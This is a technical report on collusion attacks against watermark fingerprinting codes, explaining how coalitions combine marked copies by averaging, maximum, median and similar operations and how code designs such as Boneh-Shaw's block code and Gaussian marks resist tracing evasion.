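# Maximum, median and other non-linear collusion attacks on watermark codes, from media files to neural network weights

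## Marked copies and the ways a coalition can combine them

A distributor who sends the same film, dataset or neural network to many recipients can hide a different weak signal, called a watermark, in each recipient's copy. If a copy later turns up in public, the distributor looks for the signal to find out whose copy it was. Much of the literature calls a recipient-specific watermark a fingerprint; this report calls it a mark.

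In a collusion attack, several recipients compare their marked copies and compute a new one from them, the pooled copy, to avoid being identified. These recipients are called colluders and together form a coalition; all other recipients are innocent. The simplest attack averages the copies. Other attacks take the largest value or the median at each position, and are non-linear because the output is not a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. How well the distributor can still trace the colluders, meaning work out from the pooled copy who took part, depends on both the attack and the kind of mark.

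### Why distributors mark copies

Encryption protects a file only until the recipient decrypts it. *Digital Fingerprinting for Multimedia Security and Forensics*, a 2007 overview from a University of Maryland research group, gives two examples of distributors with this problem. Government agencies share classified material with each other and with allies, and film studios send preview copies of unreleased films to Oscar voters. Some of the material leaks in both cases. In the 2004 Oscar season, the studios marked the preview copies and caught a few pirates. Liu's *Multimedia Forensics for Traitors Tracing* describes one such case from January 2004, in which a studio used an invisible mark to trace a pirated version of *The Last Samurai* and the police made an arrest.

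Marking doesn't stop anyone from copying. Ergun, Kilian and Kumar (1999), in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks*, call it a less ambitious use of watermarks than the "do not copy" signal, which every player and copying machine would have to obey. They knew of no such signal that had survived a serious attack. Marking has since spread beyond media. *NCorr-FP* (2025), for example, describes a way to mark tables of structured data, and the threats it lists again include recipients who average their copies.

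### The additive mark and its detection

The standard way to mark an image is to add noise that only the distributor can recognise. Liu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing*, write the copy for recipient $i$ as

$$y_i(j) = x(j) + a(j)\,s_i(j)$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the image. A component is one number in the marked object, such as a pixel or a coefficient of a frequency transform (in a neural network it would be a weight). $x(j)$ is the original value, $s_i(j)$ is the recipient's mark, and $a(j)$ is the just-noticeable difference, the largest change at that component that a viewer would fail to see. The scaling matters in practice. A smooth sky tolerates very little noise and a flower bed tolerates a lot, so the mark is weak in the first and strong in the second.

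To identify a leaked copy, the distributor subtracts the original and divides by $a(j)$, which leaves an extracted mark $w$. The distributor then correlates $w$ with every mark on file, by multiplying component by component and adding up:

$$\langle w, s_i\rangle = \sum_j w(j)\,s_i(j)$$

A typical setting in the simulations of Liu and colleagues shows why this works. Each mark has 10,000 components, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/9. If the leaked copy is recipient 7's, unaltered, its correlation with mark 7 is a sum of 10,000 squares, about 1,111. Its correlation with anyone else's mark is a sum of products that are negative as often as positive, so it averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 11. The gap between the right recipient and the others is therefore roughly a hundred standard deviations. Compression, noise and collusion reduce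 that margin. In practice the detector rescales the correlation so that its standard deviation for an innocent recipient is about 1, and accuses any recipient whose rescaled correlation exceeds a threshold, usually between 3 and 6.

Tracing works better when the detector has the original image. Without it, the detector has to treat the image itself as noise, and Liu puts the typical ratio of mark power to noise power at 1 to 100, compared with 1 to 1 when the detector can subtract the original. The party doing the tracing is normally the owner, so it is reasonable to assume access to the original. The owner can also line the suspect copy up with the original to undo geometric changes such as rotation, which can otherwise defeat detection. In a test by Liu and colleagues on one marked photograph, heavy JPEG compression lowered the detection score only from 13.5 to 8.3, while rotating the image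 by one degree lowered it to 1.1, no better than an unmarked image.

A lone pirate knows $y_1(j)$ but neither $x(j)$ nor $s_1(j)$, and so cannot tell the mark from the picture. With a second copy, the pirate can compute the difference $y_1(j) - y_2(j)$, in which the original cancels and only the marks remain.

### Eight ways to pool copies

Suppose $c$ colluders hold the values $y_1(j), \dots, y_c(j)$ at component $j$. The table defines the operations most common in the literature and applies each to an example from Liu and colleagues, in which a pixel has the values 172, 173 and 176 in three copies.

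| Operation | Value in the pooled copy | Result for 172, 173, 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | sum of the $c$ values, divided by $c$ | 173⅔ |
| Minimum | smallest value | 172 |
| Maximum | largest value | 176 |
| Median | middle value; for even $c$, the mean of the middle two | 173 |
| Midpoint ("minmax") | (minimum + maximum) / 2 | 174 |
| Modified negative | minimum + maximum − median | 175 |
| Randomized negative | minimum or maximum, with probability ½ each | 172 or 176 |
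| Interleaving | value of a randomly chosen colluder | 172, 173 or 176 |

The coalition repeats the operation at every component, with fresh random choices for the last two. The minimum, maximum and median are order statistics, values at a given rank once the numbers are in order, and the next three operations in the table combine order statistics. The modified negative looks odd but has a simple reading: it reflects the median in the midpoint. Here the median is 1 below the midpoint of 174, so the output is 1 above it. (Pixels are whole numbers, so the average would become 174 as well, and for this particular pixel nobody could tell it from the midpoint.)

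None of these operations requires the coalition to know the original or the marks. Adding the same number to all the copies adds that number to the output, and multiplying all the marks by the same positive $a(j)$ multiplies the pooled mark by $a(j)$. For the maximum, for instance,

$$\max_k\big(x(j) + a(j)s_k(j)\big) = x(j) + a(j)\max_k s_k(j)$$

If the unmarked pixel was 174, the three marks contributed −2, −1 and +2, and a coalition that outputs 176 has in effect taken the maximum of the marks. The analysis can therefore ignore the picture and study only the marks, provided the coalition works on the same numbers that carry them. If the distributor marked frequency coefficients and the coalition takes the maximum of pixels, this equivalence fails. Averaging avoids the problem because the usual frequency transforms are linear, so the average of the pixels transforms into the average of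 the coefficients.

Averaging keeps every colluder's mark, each at $1/c$ of its strength. Colluders could choose unequal weights, provided the weights add up to 1 so that the image keeps its brightness, but a larger weight puts a colluder at greater risk, and Liu and colleagues expect colluders to insist on equal shares. Interleaving takes each component from one colluder at full strength and drops the others' values. Over many components each colluder supplies about a $1/c$ share, so the expected correlation with each colluder's mark falls to $1/c$ of its former value, as it does under averaging. Cut-and-paste, an older version of the same idea, joins the left half of the picture from one copy to the right half from another.

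The maximum also passes on one colluder's value for each component, but the choice depends on the marks, because only the largest value gets through. This systematically skews the pooled mark towards high values, so it is no longer a diluted sample of the colluders' marks. The median skews the mark differently, by discarding extremes on both sides.

### Two copies are a special case

With two copies, the attacks in the table reduce to four: average, minimum, maximum and random choice. The median of two values is their mean, and so is the midpoint of the minimum and the maximum. The modified negative subtracts that mean from the sum of the two values, which gives the mean again. For the values 172 and 176, the average, median, midpoint and modified negative are all 174. The randomized negative picks the smaller or the larger value by coin flip, which is equivalent to interleaving, where the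 coin flip picks one of the two colluders.

The median of an even number of values is usually the average of the middle two, so the median is a separate attack only with three or more copies. An experiment that combines two copies by median under this convention tests only averaging. Software that returns the lower of the two middle values would instead run the minimum attack on two copies. With four copies, the usual convention can also produce a value that no colluder holds. For example, the values 172, 173, 176 and 180 have median 174.5, average 175.25 and midpoint 176.

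### Why any value in the range looks right

Every operation in the table returns a number between the smallest and largest values that the coalition holds. Liu and colleagues explain that a coalition can output any such number in an image without worrying about quality, because the distributor has to sell copies that look right and so keeps each $y_i(j)$ within the just-noticeable difference of $x(j)$. The smallest and largest values therefore lie in that band, and so does everything between them. Where all the copies agree, every operation returns the common value. Designers of watermark codes adopt this as a formal premise, the marking assumption. Colluders can also alter values on which they agree, as *NCorr-FP* notes for datasets, but then they are guessing and may spoil the product.

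The argument holds only if every component of every copy stays inside the band. Normally distributed marks violate this condition slightly. With variance 1/9, the just-noticeable difference sits at three standard deviations, and about 0.3% of components exceed it. This hardly matters in one copy, but the maximum of 75 copies exceeds the upper limit whenever any of the 75 does, which happens at nearly one component in ten. The minimum falls below the lower limit equally often. Liu and colleagues combined 75 copies by minimum and got visibly degraded images, while averaging did much less damage. Their remedy is to truncate the distribution at the just-noticeable difference, which keeps every copy inside the band but also guarantees that the coalition's combined copy stays there.

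The argument also depends on judging quality one component at a time. Ergun and colleagues instead use the total Euclidean distance between a copy and the original. If every copy lies within a given distance of the original, so does their average, but their maximum may not. Suppose each of $c$ copies has one component raised by $d$, and it is a different component in each copy. Every copy is then at distance $d$ from the original, but the maximum contains all the alterations and is at distance $d\sqrt{c}$. Judging each component separately is probably better for images, and Ergun and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not always a good measure of fidelity. For network weights, which act jointly on the output, neither approach is obviously right.

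### Escaping, framing and the two errors

A coalition may only want to stop the distributor from tracing anyone. *Collusion-resistant and privacy-preserving P2P multimedia distribution based on recombined fingerprinting* (2017) adds a more malicious aim, which is to make the pooled copy point to an innocent buyer.

Deliberately framing an innocent recipient is hard when marks are independent and additive. The coalition has never seen that recipient's mark, so whatever it computes from its own copies is statistically independent of the mark, and the expected correlation is zero for all eight operations. An innocent recipient can still be implicated by chance, and an operation that leaves a larger pooled mark makes this more likely. Marks built from codewords, which are strings of symbols that follow a design, don't automatically have this protection, because a mixture of some recipients' strings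 may resemble another recipient's.

Ergun and colleagues call it unfortunate when a distributor fails to identify any of the colluders (a false negative) and catastrophic when the distributor accuses an innocent person (a false positive). Catching only 10% of pirates still deters some of them, but a distributor who accuses the wrong person 1% of the time may never again be able to accuse anyone credibly. If colluders successfully frame an innocent person and nobody else is accused, the distributor makes both errors at once.

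Raising the threshold reduces the risk of accusing innocent recipients but makes colluders harder to catch, and a larger number of recipients requires a higher threshold. At a threshold of 3, an innocent recipient's score exceeds the threshold by chance about once in a thousand tests. With 100 recipients and three colluders, there are 97 innocents to test, and the chance of accusing at least one of them is about 9%. At a threshold of 6, the chance for each innocent drops to about one in a billion, so the chance of accusing anyone among a million innocents is only about one in a thousand. But the colluders' scores must exceed the same threshold, and pooling their copies has already lowered those scores.

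The right detection threshold depends on what the distributor wants from tracing. Liu distinguishes catching at least one colluder while accusing no innocent users, catching a larger fraction of the colluders while putting more innocent users under suspicion, and catching all of the colluders. Only the first is fit to support an accusation on its own, given the harm a false positive does. A distributor who only wants a shortlist for further investigation can use a lower threshold.

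## Codes that survive comparison of copies, 1995–1998

A distributor who embeds strings of symbols instead of independent noise loses the automatic protection against framing and has to restore it by choosing suitable strings. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998; shorter version at CRYPTO 1995) gave the first strings with a proven guarantee. It assumes very little about how the colluders combine their copies, so the guarantee covers the maximum, the median and every other operation, but the code has to be very long.

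### The marking assumption

Each of $n$ recipients gets a codeword of $m$ symbols, here 0s and 1s. The distributor hides the symbols at secret positions in the work, which are the same for every recipient. Colluders who compare copies find the positions where their symbols differ, but where their symbols agree, they cannot tell a hidden symbol from ordinary content. The marking assumption is that their pooled copy keeps the symbol at every position where they all agree. At the other positions, they may write 0 or 1 (some versions also let them make the symbol unreadable).

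The original motivation for the marking assumption fits software best. In *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption*, Anthapadmanabhan, Barg and Dumer explain that changing an arbitrary digit of a program may break it, while a digit that differs between two working copies must be safe to change. For images, the assumption requires an embedding robust enough that small changes elsewhere don't flip any symbols.

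For a coalition with codewords $u_1, \dots, u_c$, the words it can produce are

$$E(u_1,\dots,u_c) = \{\,y \in \{0,1\}^m : y_j = u_{1j} \text{ wherever } u_{1j} = \dots = u_{cj}\,\}$$

Colluders whose codewords differ at $k$ positions can produce $2^k$ words. For example, colluders with 0011 and 0101 can produce 0001, 0011, 0101 and 0111. The first is the bitwise minimum of their two codewords, and the last is the bitwise maximum.

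The rule has two versions, which differ only when the alphabet has more than two symbols. Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues call it narrow-sense if the coalition may only write symbols that one of its members holds, and wide-sense if it may write any symbol of the alphabet where its members differ. The maximum, the minimum and the median of an odd number of values always satisfy the narrow version, because they return a value that a member holds. An average may violate it, as when colluders with levels 0 and 2 produce level 1.

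A code is secure against $c$ colluders with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every coalition of at most $c$ recipients and every strategy it might follow,

$$\Pr[\text{the distributor accuses nobody, or accuses an innocent recipient}] \le \varepsilon$$

The definition treats the two errors alike and requires identifying only one colluder. Peikert (2006) points out in *Cryptographic Error Correction* that no code can guarantee more, because some members of a coalition may contribute nothing to the pooled copy.

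### Why some error always remains

Boneh and Shaw showed that $\varepsilon$ cannot be zero for binary codes with at least three recipients, two of whom may collude. For any three codewords, the majority word has at each position the symbol that at least two of them share. Any two of the three recipients can produce this word, because where their codewords agree, the shared symbol is the majority symbol, and where they differ, the recipients can write either symbol.

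Now suppose the code is fixed and public, and the majority word turns up in a leaked copy. Any two of recipients 1, 2 and 3 could have made it, and whoever the distributor accuses is innocent for one of the three possible pairs. So the distributor errs with probability at least 1/3 against at least one of the pairs, however long the code is.

The distributor can get around this by choosing the code with secret randomness. To write the majority word, recipients 1 and 2 have to match recipient 3's symbol at every position where their own symbols differ, and without knowing the random choices they have to guess. The chance that they guess all of these symbols correctly falls quickly as the number of such positions grows, but it never reaches zero, which is why the guarantee includes an $\varepsilon$. The distributor needs to hide only the random choices. Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues follow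 the usual convention of cryptography and assume that the colluders know the whole method except for the random key.

The argument requires an alphabet of only two symbols. With three or more, three recipients may each hold a different symbol at a position, so that no symbol has a majority. Under the narrow-sense rule, some larger alphabets do permit zero-error codes, known as codes with the identifiable parent property.

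### The block code

Boneh and Shaw's basic construction gives every recipient a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, with the switch at a different place for each. For four recipients and blocks of three positions, the codewords are:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Before embedding, the distributor draws a secret random order of the nine positions and rearranges all four codewords in that order. Without this step, recipients 1 and 3, whose codewords differ in blocks 1 and 2, could frame recipient 2 with certainty by writing 0s in block 1 and 1s in block 2. After the shuffle, they see six positions where recipient 1 has a 1 and recipient 3 has a 0, but they cannot tell which three belong to which block. If they write three 0s and three 1s in these positions at random,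 they have a 1 in 20 chance of reproducing recipient 2's codeword.

The distributor, who knows the order, puts the positions of a leaked copy back into blocks and counts the 1s in each block. The accusation rule uses the count $w_s$ in block $s$, the length $d$ of each block, and the number of blocks $c = n - 1$.

1. If block 1 contains any 1, accuse recipient 1, because everybody else has only 0s there.
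2. If the last block contains any 0, accuse recipient $n$, because everybody else has only 1s there.
3. For each recipient $s$ in between, compare blocks $s-1$ and $s$. Accuse recipient $s$ if block $s-1$ has far fewer 1s than block $s$.

The third step works because recipient $s$ is the only one whose symbols differ between those two blocks. A coalition without recipient $s$ sees $2d$ positions that all look the same, so any 1s it writes there fall into the two blocks at random, in roughly equal numbers. If there are $k$ of them in total, "far fewer" means

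$$w_{s-1} < \frac{k}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{k\lambda}{2}}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{2c}{\varepsilon}$$

For four recipients and an error of one in a thousand, that is a shortfall of at least four standard deviations.

This protects the innocent, but the rule must also accuse someone every time. Suppose it accuses neither recipient 1 nor recipient $n$. Then block 1 has no 1s and the last block has $d$ of them, so the count $w_s$ of 1s in block $s$ must rise from 0 to $d$ across the blocks. A rise from block $s-1$ to block $s$ avoids an accusation only if it is at most $\sqrt{2\lambda(w_{s-1}+w_s)}$. This limit starts small and grows with the square root of the counts, so without an accusation $w_s$ stays below $2\lambda s^2$. If $d$ is at least $2\lambda c^2$, the count cannot reach $d$ by the last block without an accusation.

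That gives the length. In the restatement by Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, the code for $c+1$ recipients is secure if

$$d \ge 2c^2 \ln\frac{2c}{\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad m = cd \approx 2c^3 \ln\frac{2c}{\varepsilon}$$

At an error probability of one in a thousand, a code for four recipients needs blocks of 157 positions and codewords of 471. The codewords grow to about 20,000 positions for 11 recipients and about 24 million for 101. Peikert and colleagues consider such lengths impractical once coalitions reach about 100, since a robust embedding typically uses a lot of the image or recording for each symbol.

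### Maximum and median return a colluder's own codeword

The codewords of the block code are nested. Recipient 1 has a 1 wherever recipient 2 does, recipient 2 has a 1 wherever recipient 3 does, and so on. So the recipients' symbols follow the same order at every position, never increasing from recipient 1 to recipient $n$.

This makes pure order statistics harmless. The maximum of any group of colluders' codewords is the codeword of the lowest-numbered colluder, the minimum is that of the highest-numbered, and the median of an odd number of codewords is that of the colluder in the middle. Shuffling the positions doesn't change this, because each operation works on one position at a time.

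*Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2018) lists five attacks that are common in the study of binary codes. For comparison, the table applies these five and the minimum attack to a coalition of recipients 1, 2 and 4.

| Attack on symbols | Numerical counterpart | Share of 1s in blocks 1, 2, 3 | Whose codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-1: write 1 if anyone has a 1 | Maximum | 1, 1, 1 | Recipient 1 |
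| All-0: write 0 if anyone has a 0 | Minimum | 0, 0, 0 | Recipient 4 |
| Majority vote | Median | 0, 1, 1 | Recipient 2 |
| Minority vote, where symbols differ | Modified negative | 1, 0, 0 | Nobody |
| Coin flip, where symbols differ | Randomized negative | about ½, ½, ½ | Nobody |
| Interleaving | Interleaving | about ⅓, ⅔, ⅔ | Nobody |

Blocks 2 and 3 have the same expected share in every row because recipient 3 is innocent and the coalition cannot tell these blocks apart. The minority vote produces a word that belongs to no recipient, but it is easy to trace because the 1s in block 1 and the 0s in block 3 identify recipients 1 and 4, respectively, as colluders.

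The median of an even number of copies is usually the average of the two middle values. When all four recipients collude, those values come from recipients 2 and 3, whose copies differ throughout block 2, so the median there is ½, which is neither symbol. If the distributor's reader resolves each ½ at random, about half the positions in block 2 become 1s, and with long enough blocks the rule accuses recipients 2 and 3, both guilty.

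If coalitions could use only the maximum, the minimum and odd-sized medians, one position per block would be enough. The four codewords would be 111, 011, 001 and 000, and the distributor could look up the pooled word directly, without error if the embedding is noise-free. A code for 101 recipients would need 100 positions instead of 24 million.

The extra length protects against coalitions that mix their symbols. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) uses the same four-recipient example but describes a simpler rule, which accuses recipient $i$ if block $i$ is the first with a majority of 1s. This works against a majority vote, since the pooled copy then contains a clean codeword. But suppose recipients 1, 2 and 4 write 0s in block 1, which they can recognise because only recipient 1 has 1s there, and scatter exactly three 1s at random over the six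 positions of blocks 2 and 3. One of those two blocks gets a majority of 1s, and half the time it is block 3, so the simpler rule accuses recipient 3, who is innocent. Longer blocks don't help as long as the coalition fills half of the two blocks with 1s. Boneh and Shaw's rule, with blocks of 157 positions, handles the same attack. It accuses recipients 2 and 4 but not recipient 3, because blocks 2 and 3 show no suspicious difference.

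All this assumes that the same physical value, say a slightly brighter pixel, means 1 at every position. If a brighter pixel means 0 at some positions, a coalition that takes the maximum of the pixels writes a 0 at those positions whenever any member's copy has a 0, and a 1 at the others whenever any member's copy has a 1. The result is a mixture of its two outermost members' codewords. The median of an odd number of copies is unaffected, because reversing the order of the values leaves the middle one in the middle.

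### Serving more recipients

In the block code, each additional recipient requires another block and makes every block longer. At an error probability of one in a thousand, a million recipients would need more than $10^{19}$ positions. But a distributor with that many recipients may only fear coalitions of ten or twenty. Boneh and Shaw's second construction takes advantage of this through concatenation, a standard technique that puts one code inside another.

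The distributor gives each recipient a random string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $2c$ letters. It then replaces each letter with the corresponding codeword from the block code for $2c$ recipients, and applies a separate secret shuffle to each of the $L$ segments.

To trace a leaked copy, the distributor first applies the block code's accusation rule to each segment. This identifies a letter that at least one colluder holds in that segment, rather than a guilty recipient. The coalition supplied all $L$ letters in the resulting string, so at least one of the $c$ colluders must match it in at least $L/c$ places. An innocent recipient's letters are random and match in only about $L/(2c)$ places. The distributor accuses the recipient with the most matches.

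To separate $L/c$ from $L/2c$ reliably for every innocent recipient, $L$ has to grow in proportion to $c\log(n/\varepsilon)$. Each segment has a length of order $c^3\log(1/\varepsilon)$, apart from a smaller logarithmic term, since the rule has to work in all the segments. Multiplying the two gives the length that Peikert reports for the concatenated code:

$$m = O\!\left(c^4 \,\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

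The length now depends on the number of recipients only through a logarithm, though the power of $c$ has risen from three to four.

Concatenation also changes the effect of order statistics. Within a segment, the maximum still returns the codeword of a letter that some colluder holds. But the next segment may carry a different colluder's letter, because the letters are random and nobody has the highest-ranking one every time. The pooled copy as a whole is no longer any single recipient's codeword. Like a cut-and-paste copy, it consists of intact segments from different colluders. The nested blocks still make each segment easy to read, but the distributor needs the long string of letters to work out who was involved.

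### How short a secure code can be

Boneh and Shaw also proved that every secure code must have length at least about $\tfrac12(c-3)\log\frac{1}{c\varepsilon}$. This bound is linear in $c$, while the length of their own block code is cubic. In 2003 Peikert and colleagues used an attack that works against any binary code to raise the bound to quadratic in $c$, still a factor of $c$ below the block code's length.

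Any $c+1$ recipients can form $c+1$ coalitions that each leave out exactly one of them. If all these coalitions produced the same pooled copies with the same probabilities, tracing would be hopeless, because each recipient is innocent in one of the cases and the copy would not reveal which case applies. The coalitions therefore try to behave as similarly as possible. At each position, a coalition counts how many of its members have a 1, then chooses the pooled copy's bit by flipping a coin whose bias depends only on that count. If $i$ of the $c+1$ recipients have a 1 there, a coalition missing one of those $i$ counts $i-1$, and the others count $i$. The counts never differ by more than one, so the coalitions use nearly the same coins.

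The bias has to rise from 0, when nobody has a 1, to 1, when everybody does, and the shape of the rise matters. It takes only about $1/\delta$ flips to tell a coin that never shows heads from one that shows heads with probability $\delta$, but about $1/\delta^2$ flips to tell probability ½ from ½ + $\delta$. The coalition should therefore raise the bias slowly near the ends and faster in the middle. In Peikert's version, a coalition in which a fraction $r$ of the members have a 1 writes a 1 with probability

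$$b(r) = 3r^2 - 2r^3$$

This formula is the probability that a majority of three random draws from the coalition, with replacement, are 1s. The coalition can therefore carry out the attack by drawing three members this way at each position and taking the median of their symbols. If only one of $c$ colluders has a 1, interleaving passes it on with probability $1/c$, but the median of three draws does so with probability of only about $3/c^2$. Taking the median of a fresh random sample at each position is close to the best possible attack, whereas a median over the whole coalition leaves a clean codeword in the block code. The sampling attack also works without knowledge of which physical value means 1, as Peikert notes, because swapping the two symbols doesn't change the procedure.

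Each position gives the distributor only about $1/c^2$ units of evidence about which coalition was at work, and an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ units. This leads to the general bound

$$m = \Omega\!\left(c^2 \log\frac{1}{c\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times".

The original proof applies only when the error rate $\varepsilon$ is so small that $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is at least a constant times $k\log c$, where $k$ is the expected number of different column types in the code. A column type is the pattern of 0s and 1s that the recipients have at one position, and $c+1$ recipients allow up to $2^{c+1}$ of them. For a code that uses many types, $\varepsilon$ would have to be far smaller than any distributor would need. Some restriction on $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable, because a distributor who accuses one of the $c+1$ recipients at random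 is right with probability $c/(c+1)$. Peikert reports that a later analysis by Tardos extended the bound to error rates below about $1/c^2$, which removes most of the restriction.

A coalition can attack the block code more effectively than by flipping coins everywhere. If recipient $j$ is missing, the other $c$ can recognise every block except $j-1$ and $j$ by looking at which of them have 1s. In the blocks they recognise, they write exactly the planned number of 1s, so the counts rise smoothly and these blocks provide no evidence. They fill only the $2d$ positions of the remaining two blocks at random. (If the missing recipient is the first or the last, the coalition cannot tell which of the two it is, and guesses.) The evidence must now come from about $2d$ positions instead of all $cd$, so $d$ must be of order $c^2\log(1/c\varepsilon)$. Whatever the accusation rule, the whole code then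 needs a length of order $c^3\log(1/c\varepsilon)$, and Boneh and Shaw's construction is about as short as it can be.

A designer might hope to save length by repeating and shuffling a better set of column types. Peikert and colleagues show that there is little to gain. Their result covers codes with a public set of column types, each repeated $d$ times, in which only the shuffle is secret and every coalition faces a similar number of lookalike columns. Such a code must satisfy

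$$m = \Omega\!\left(\frac{c^3}{\log c}\,\log\frac{1}{c\varepsilon}\right)$$

again for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. The proof treats the column types as corners of a $(c+1)$-dimensional cube and joins two corners when they differ in one recipient's symbol. Joined corners are exactly the column types that a coalition missing that recipient cannot tell apart, and the shuffle protects the distributor only where such pairs exist. The block code has few of them, since its column types form a single path along the edges of the cube. A richer set can have more, but a known theorem about cubes limits the average number of neighbours to the order of $\log c$, so the saving is at most a factor of that size. Peikert and colleagues proposed a set of columns that might achieve it, but had no accusation rule for it.

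They concluded that a substantially shorter code would need a different framework, for example one that chooses the columns themselves at random and keeps them secret. Tardos's random codes did this the same year, and their length matches the general bound up to a constant factor.

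## Maximum and median attacks on numerical marks, 1996–2011

Secure codes are long because they have to withstand every way of combining copies. Marks made of independent random noise aren't guaranteed to do this, and how well they survive depends on the operation the coalition uses and the distribution the noise is drawn from. Stone compared several operations in *Analysis of attacks on image watermarks with randomized coefficients*, a 1996 technical report of the NEC Research Institute. According to Liu and colleagues, Stone showed that non-linear attacks defeat uniformly distributed marks more effectively than averaging does, and found in simulations that normally distributed marks are more robust.

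In *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia*, Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996) proposed marks with independent, normally distributed components. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the distributor adds these components to perceptually significant frequency coefficients of the image and scales each one to a tenth of the coefficient's size. Normal marks also resist a simpler attack, in which a pirate uses a histogram to find the positions and amplitudes of uniform or discrete-valued marks.

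### Why the maximum erases uniform marks

Suppose the distributor draws each component of each mark uniformly between −1 and 1. What counts for the detector's correlation is the expected product of the pooled mark and a recipient's mark at a single component. (Marks average zero, so this is also their covariance.) For a uniform value $s$ and a function $g$ without jumps, integration by parts gives

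$$E[s\,g(s)] = E\!\left[\frac{1-s^2}{2}\;g'(s)\right]$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. Take $g$ to be the coalition's output as one colluder's value $s$ varies and the other values stay fixed. The colluder's mark then survives to the extent that a small change in $s$ would change the output, and such a change counts for most when $s$ is near 0 and for nothing at ±1.

Under averaging, the output always moves by $1/c$ of the change in $s$. The weight $(1-s^2)/2$ averages 1/3, so the covariance is $1/(3c)$. Under the maximum, the output moves with $s$ only if this colluder holds the largest value $M$, which happens with probability $1/c$, and the weight is then $(1-M^2)/2$. The mean of $M^2$ for $c$ uniform values is $(c^2-c+2)/((c+1)(c+2))$, which gives

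$$E[s\,M] = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1-E[M^2]}{2} = \frac{2}{(c+1)(c+2)}$$

For two colluders, both formulas give 1/6. For 25, averaging leaves a covariance of 0.0133 and the maximum leaves 0.0028, about a fifth as much. For large coalitions, the covariance falls as $1/c^2$ under the maximum but only as $1/c$ under averaging.

The reason is that uniform marks have an upper limit. The largest of 25 values averages 0.92 and varies little, so the pooled mark is nearly the same whoever colludes. In a mark of 10,000 components with no other noise, a colluder's expected score is 20 standard deviations above that of innocent users under averaging, but only half a standard deviation above it under the maximum attack.

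A coalition that takes the midpoint of the minimum and maximum uses both the ceiling and the floor, since the original lies halfway between them. With 25 copies, this estimate is typically off by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for averaging. The error also shrinks like $1/c$ instead of $1/\sqrt{c}$, so each additional copy helps more.

### Why normal marks keep the same correlation

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2005), in *Forensic analysis of nonlinear collusion attacks for multimedia fingerprinting*, analysed the same operations on normal marks with variance $\sigma^2$. For each operation they derived the joint distribution of the pooled value and one colluder's value. For the maximum, this splits into the case in which the colluder holds the largest value and the case in which another colluder does. They then computed the expected product of the two values numerically, because the integrals have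 no closed form. It was $\sigma^2/c$ for the average, minimum, maximum, median, midpoint, modified negative and randomized negative, so a colluder's mark has the same expected correlation with the pooled copy whichever of these operations the coalition uses.

Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution, shows that this equality is exact. It has the same form as the identity for uniform values, except that the weight is constant:

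$$E[s_i\,g(s_1,\dots,s_c)] = \sigma^2\,E\!\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial s_i}\right]$$

Adding the same amount to every input of any of these operations adds that amount to the output, so the sensitivities $\partial g/\partial s_i$ of the output to the $c$ inputs add up to 1. The operations also treat all colluders alike, so each colluder's expected sensitivity is $1/c$, and the expected product is $\sigma^2/c$.

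The sensitivities differ between operations. The average is equally sensitive to every colluder, while the maximum has sensitivity 1 to whoever holds the largest value and 0 to everyone else. With an odd number of colluders, the modified negative has sensitivity +1 to the holders of the minimum and the maximum and −1 to the holder of the median. When a coin flip decides the output, as in the randomized negative and interleaving, the argument applies to each outcome separately.

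There is another way to see this, which also shows where the operations differ. The average of independent normal values is statistically independent of their deviations from that average. An operation that shifts with its inputs can therefore be split into two independent parts:

$$g(s_1,\dots,s_c) = \bar{s} + g(s_1-\bar{s},\dots,s_c-\bar{s})$$

A coalition that takes the maximum of normally distributed marks is in effect averaging its copies and adding noise that is uncorrelated with any colluder's mark.

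This is specific to the normal distribution. Liu and colleagues recommend truncating it at three standard deviations, which reintroduces an upper limit, though a high one. For 25 colluders, truncation lowers the correlation under the maximum attack by roughly a tenth, and Zhao and colleagues found that it did not change the ranking of attacks.

Marks with only two values are at the other extreme. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) uses image marks whose components differ only in sign, and its theoretical results on collusion assume ideal averaging. If ten colluders average marks with components of ±1, the result has a covariance of 1/10 with each colluder's mark. If they could take the maximum of the components themselves, the result would be +1 unless all ten had −1, and the covariance would be only $2^{1-c}$ for $c$ colluders, or 1/512 for ten, so one can infer little about the maximum from an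 analysis of averaging for such marks.

### How much noise each operation adds

To compare attacks on normal marks, it is enough to compare how strongly the pooled mark disturbs the scores. An innocent recipient's score averages zero, with a spread proportional to the root mean square of the pooled mark. With $N$ components and no other noise, the gap between the expected score of a colluder and that of an innocent recipient, in standard deviations of an innocent's score, is

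$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\sigma}{c\,\sqrt{E[g^2]}}$$

With $c = 25$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the gap is 4 divided by the root mean square of the pooled mark in units of $\sigma$. The average of 25 marks has a root mean square of 0.2, which gives a gap of 20. The median has a variance of about 0.062, so its root mean square is 0.25 and the gap is 16. The largest of 25 normal values has a mean of 1.97 and a variance of 0.26. Its mean square is $1.97^2 + 0.26 \approx 4.1$, so its root mean square is 2.03 and the gap is 2.0.

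Nearly all of the noise in the maximum comes from the offset of 1.97, which is the same at every component. The offset would do no harm if every mark summed to exactly zero, but the sum of 10,000 random components typically differs from zero by about $100\sigma$, and the offset multiplies that error. The detector can subtract the average of the extracted mark. This leaves only the variance of 0.26, or a root mean square of 0.51, and raises the gap to 7.9.

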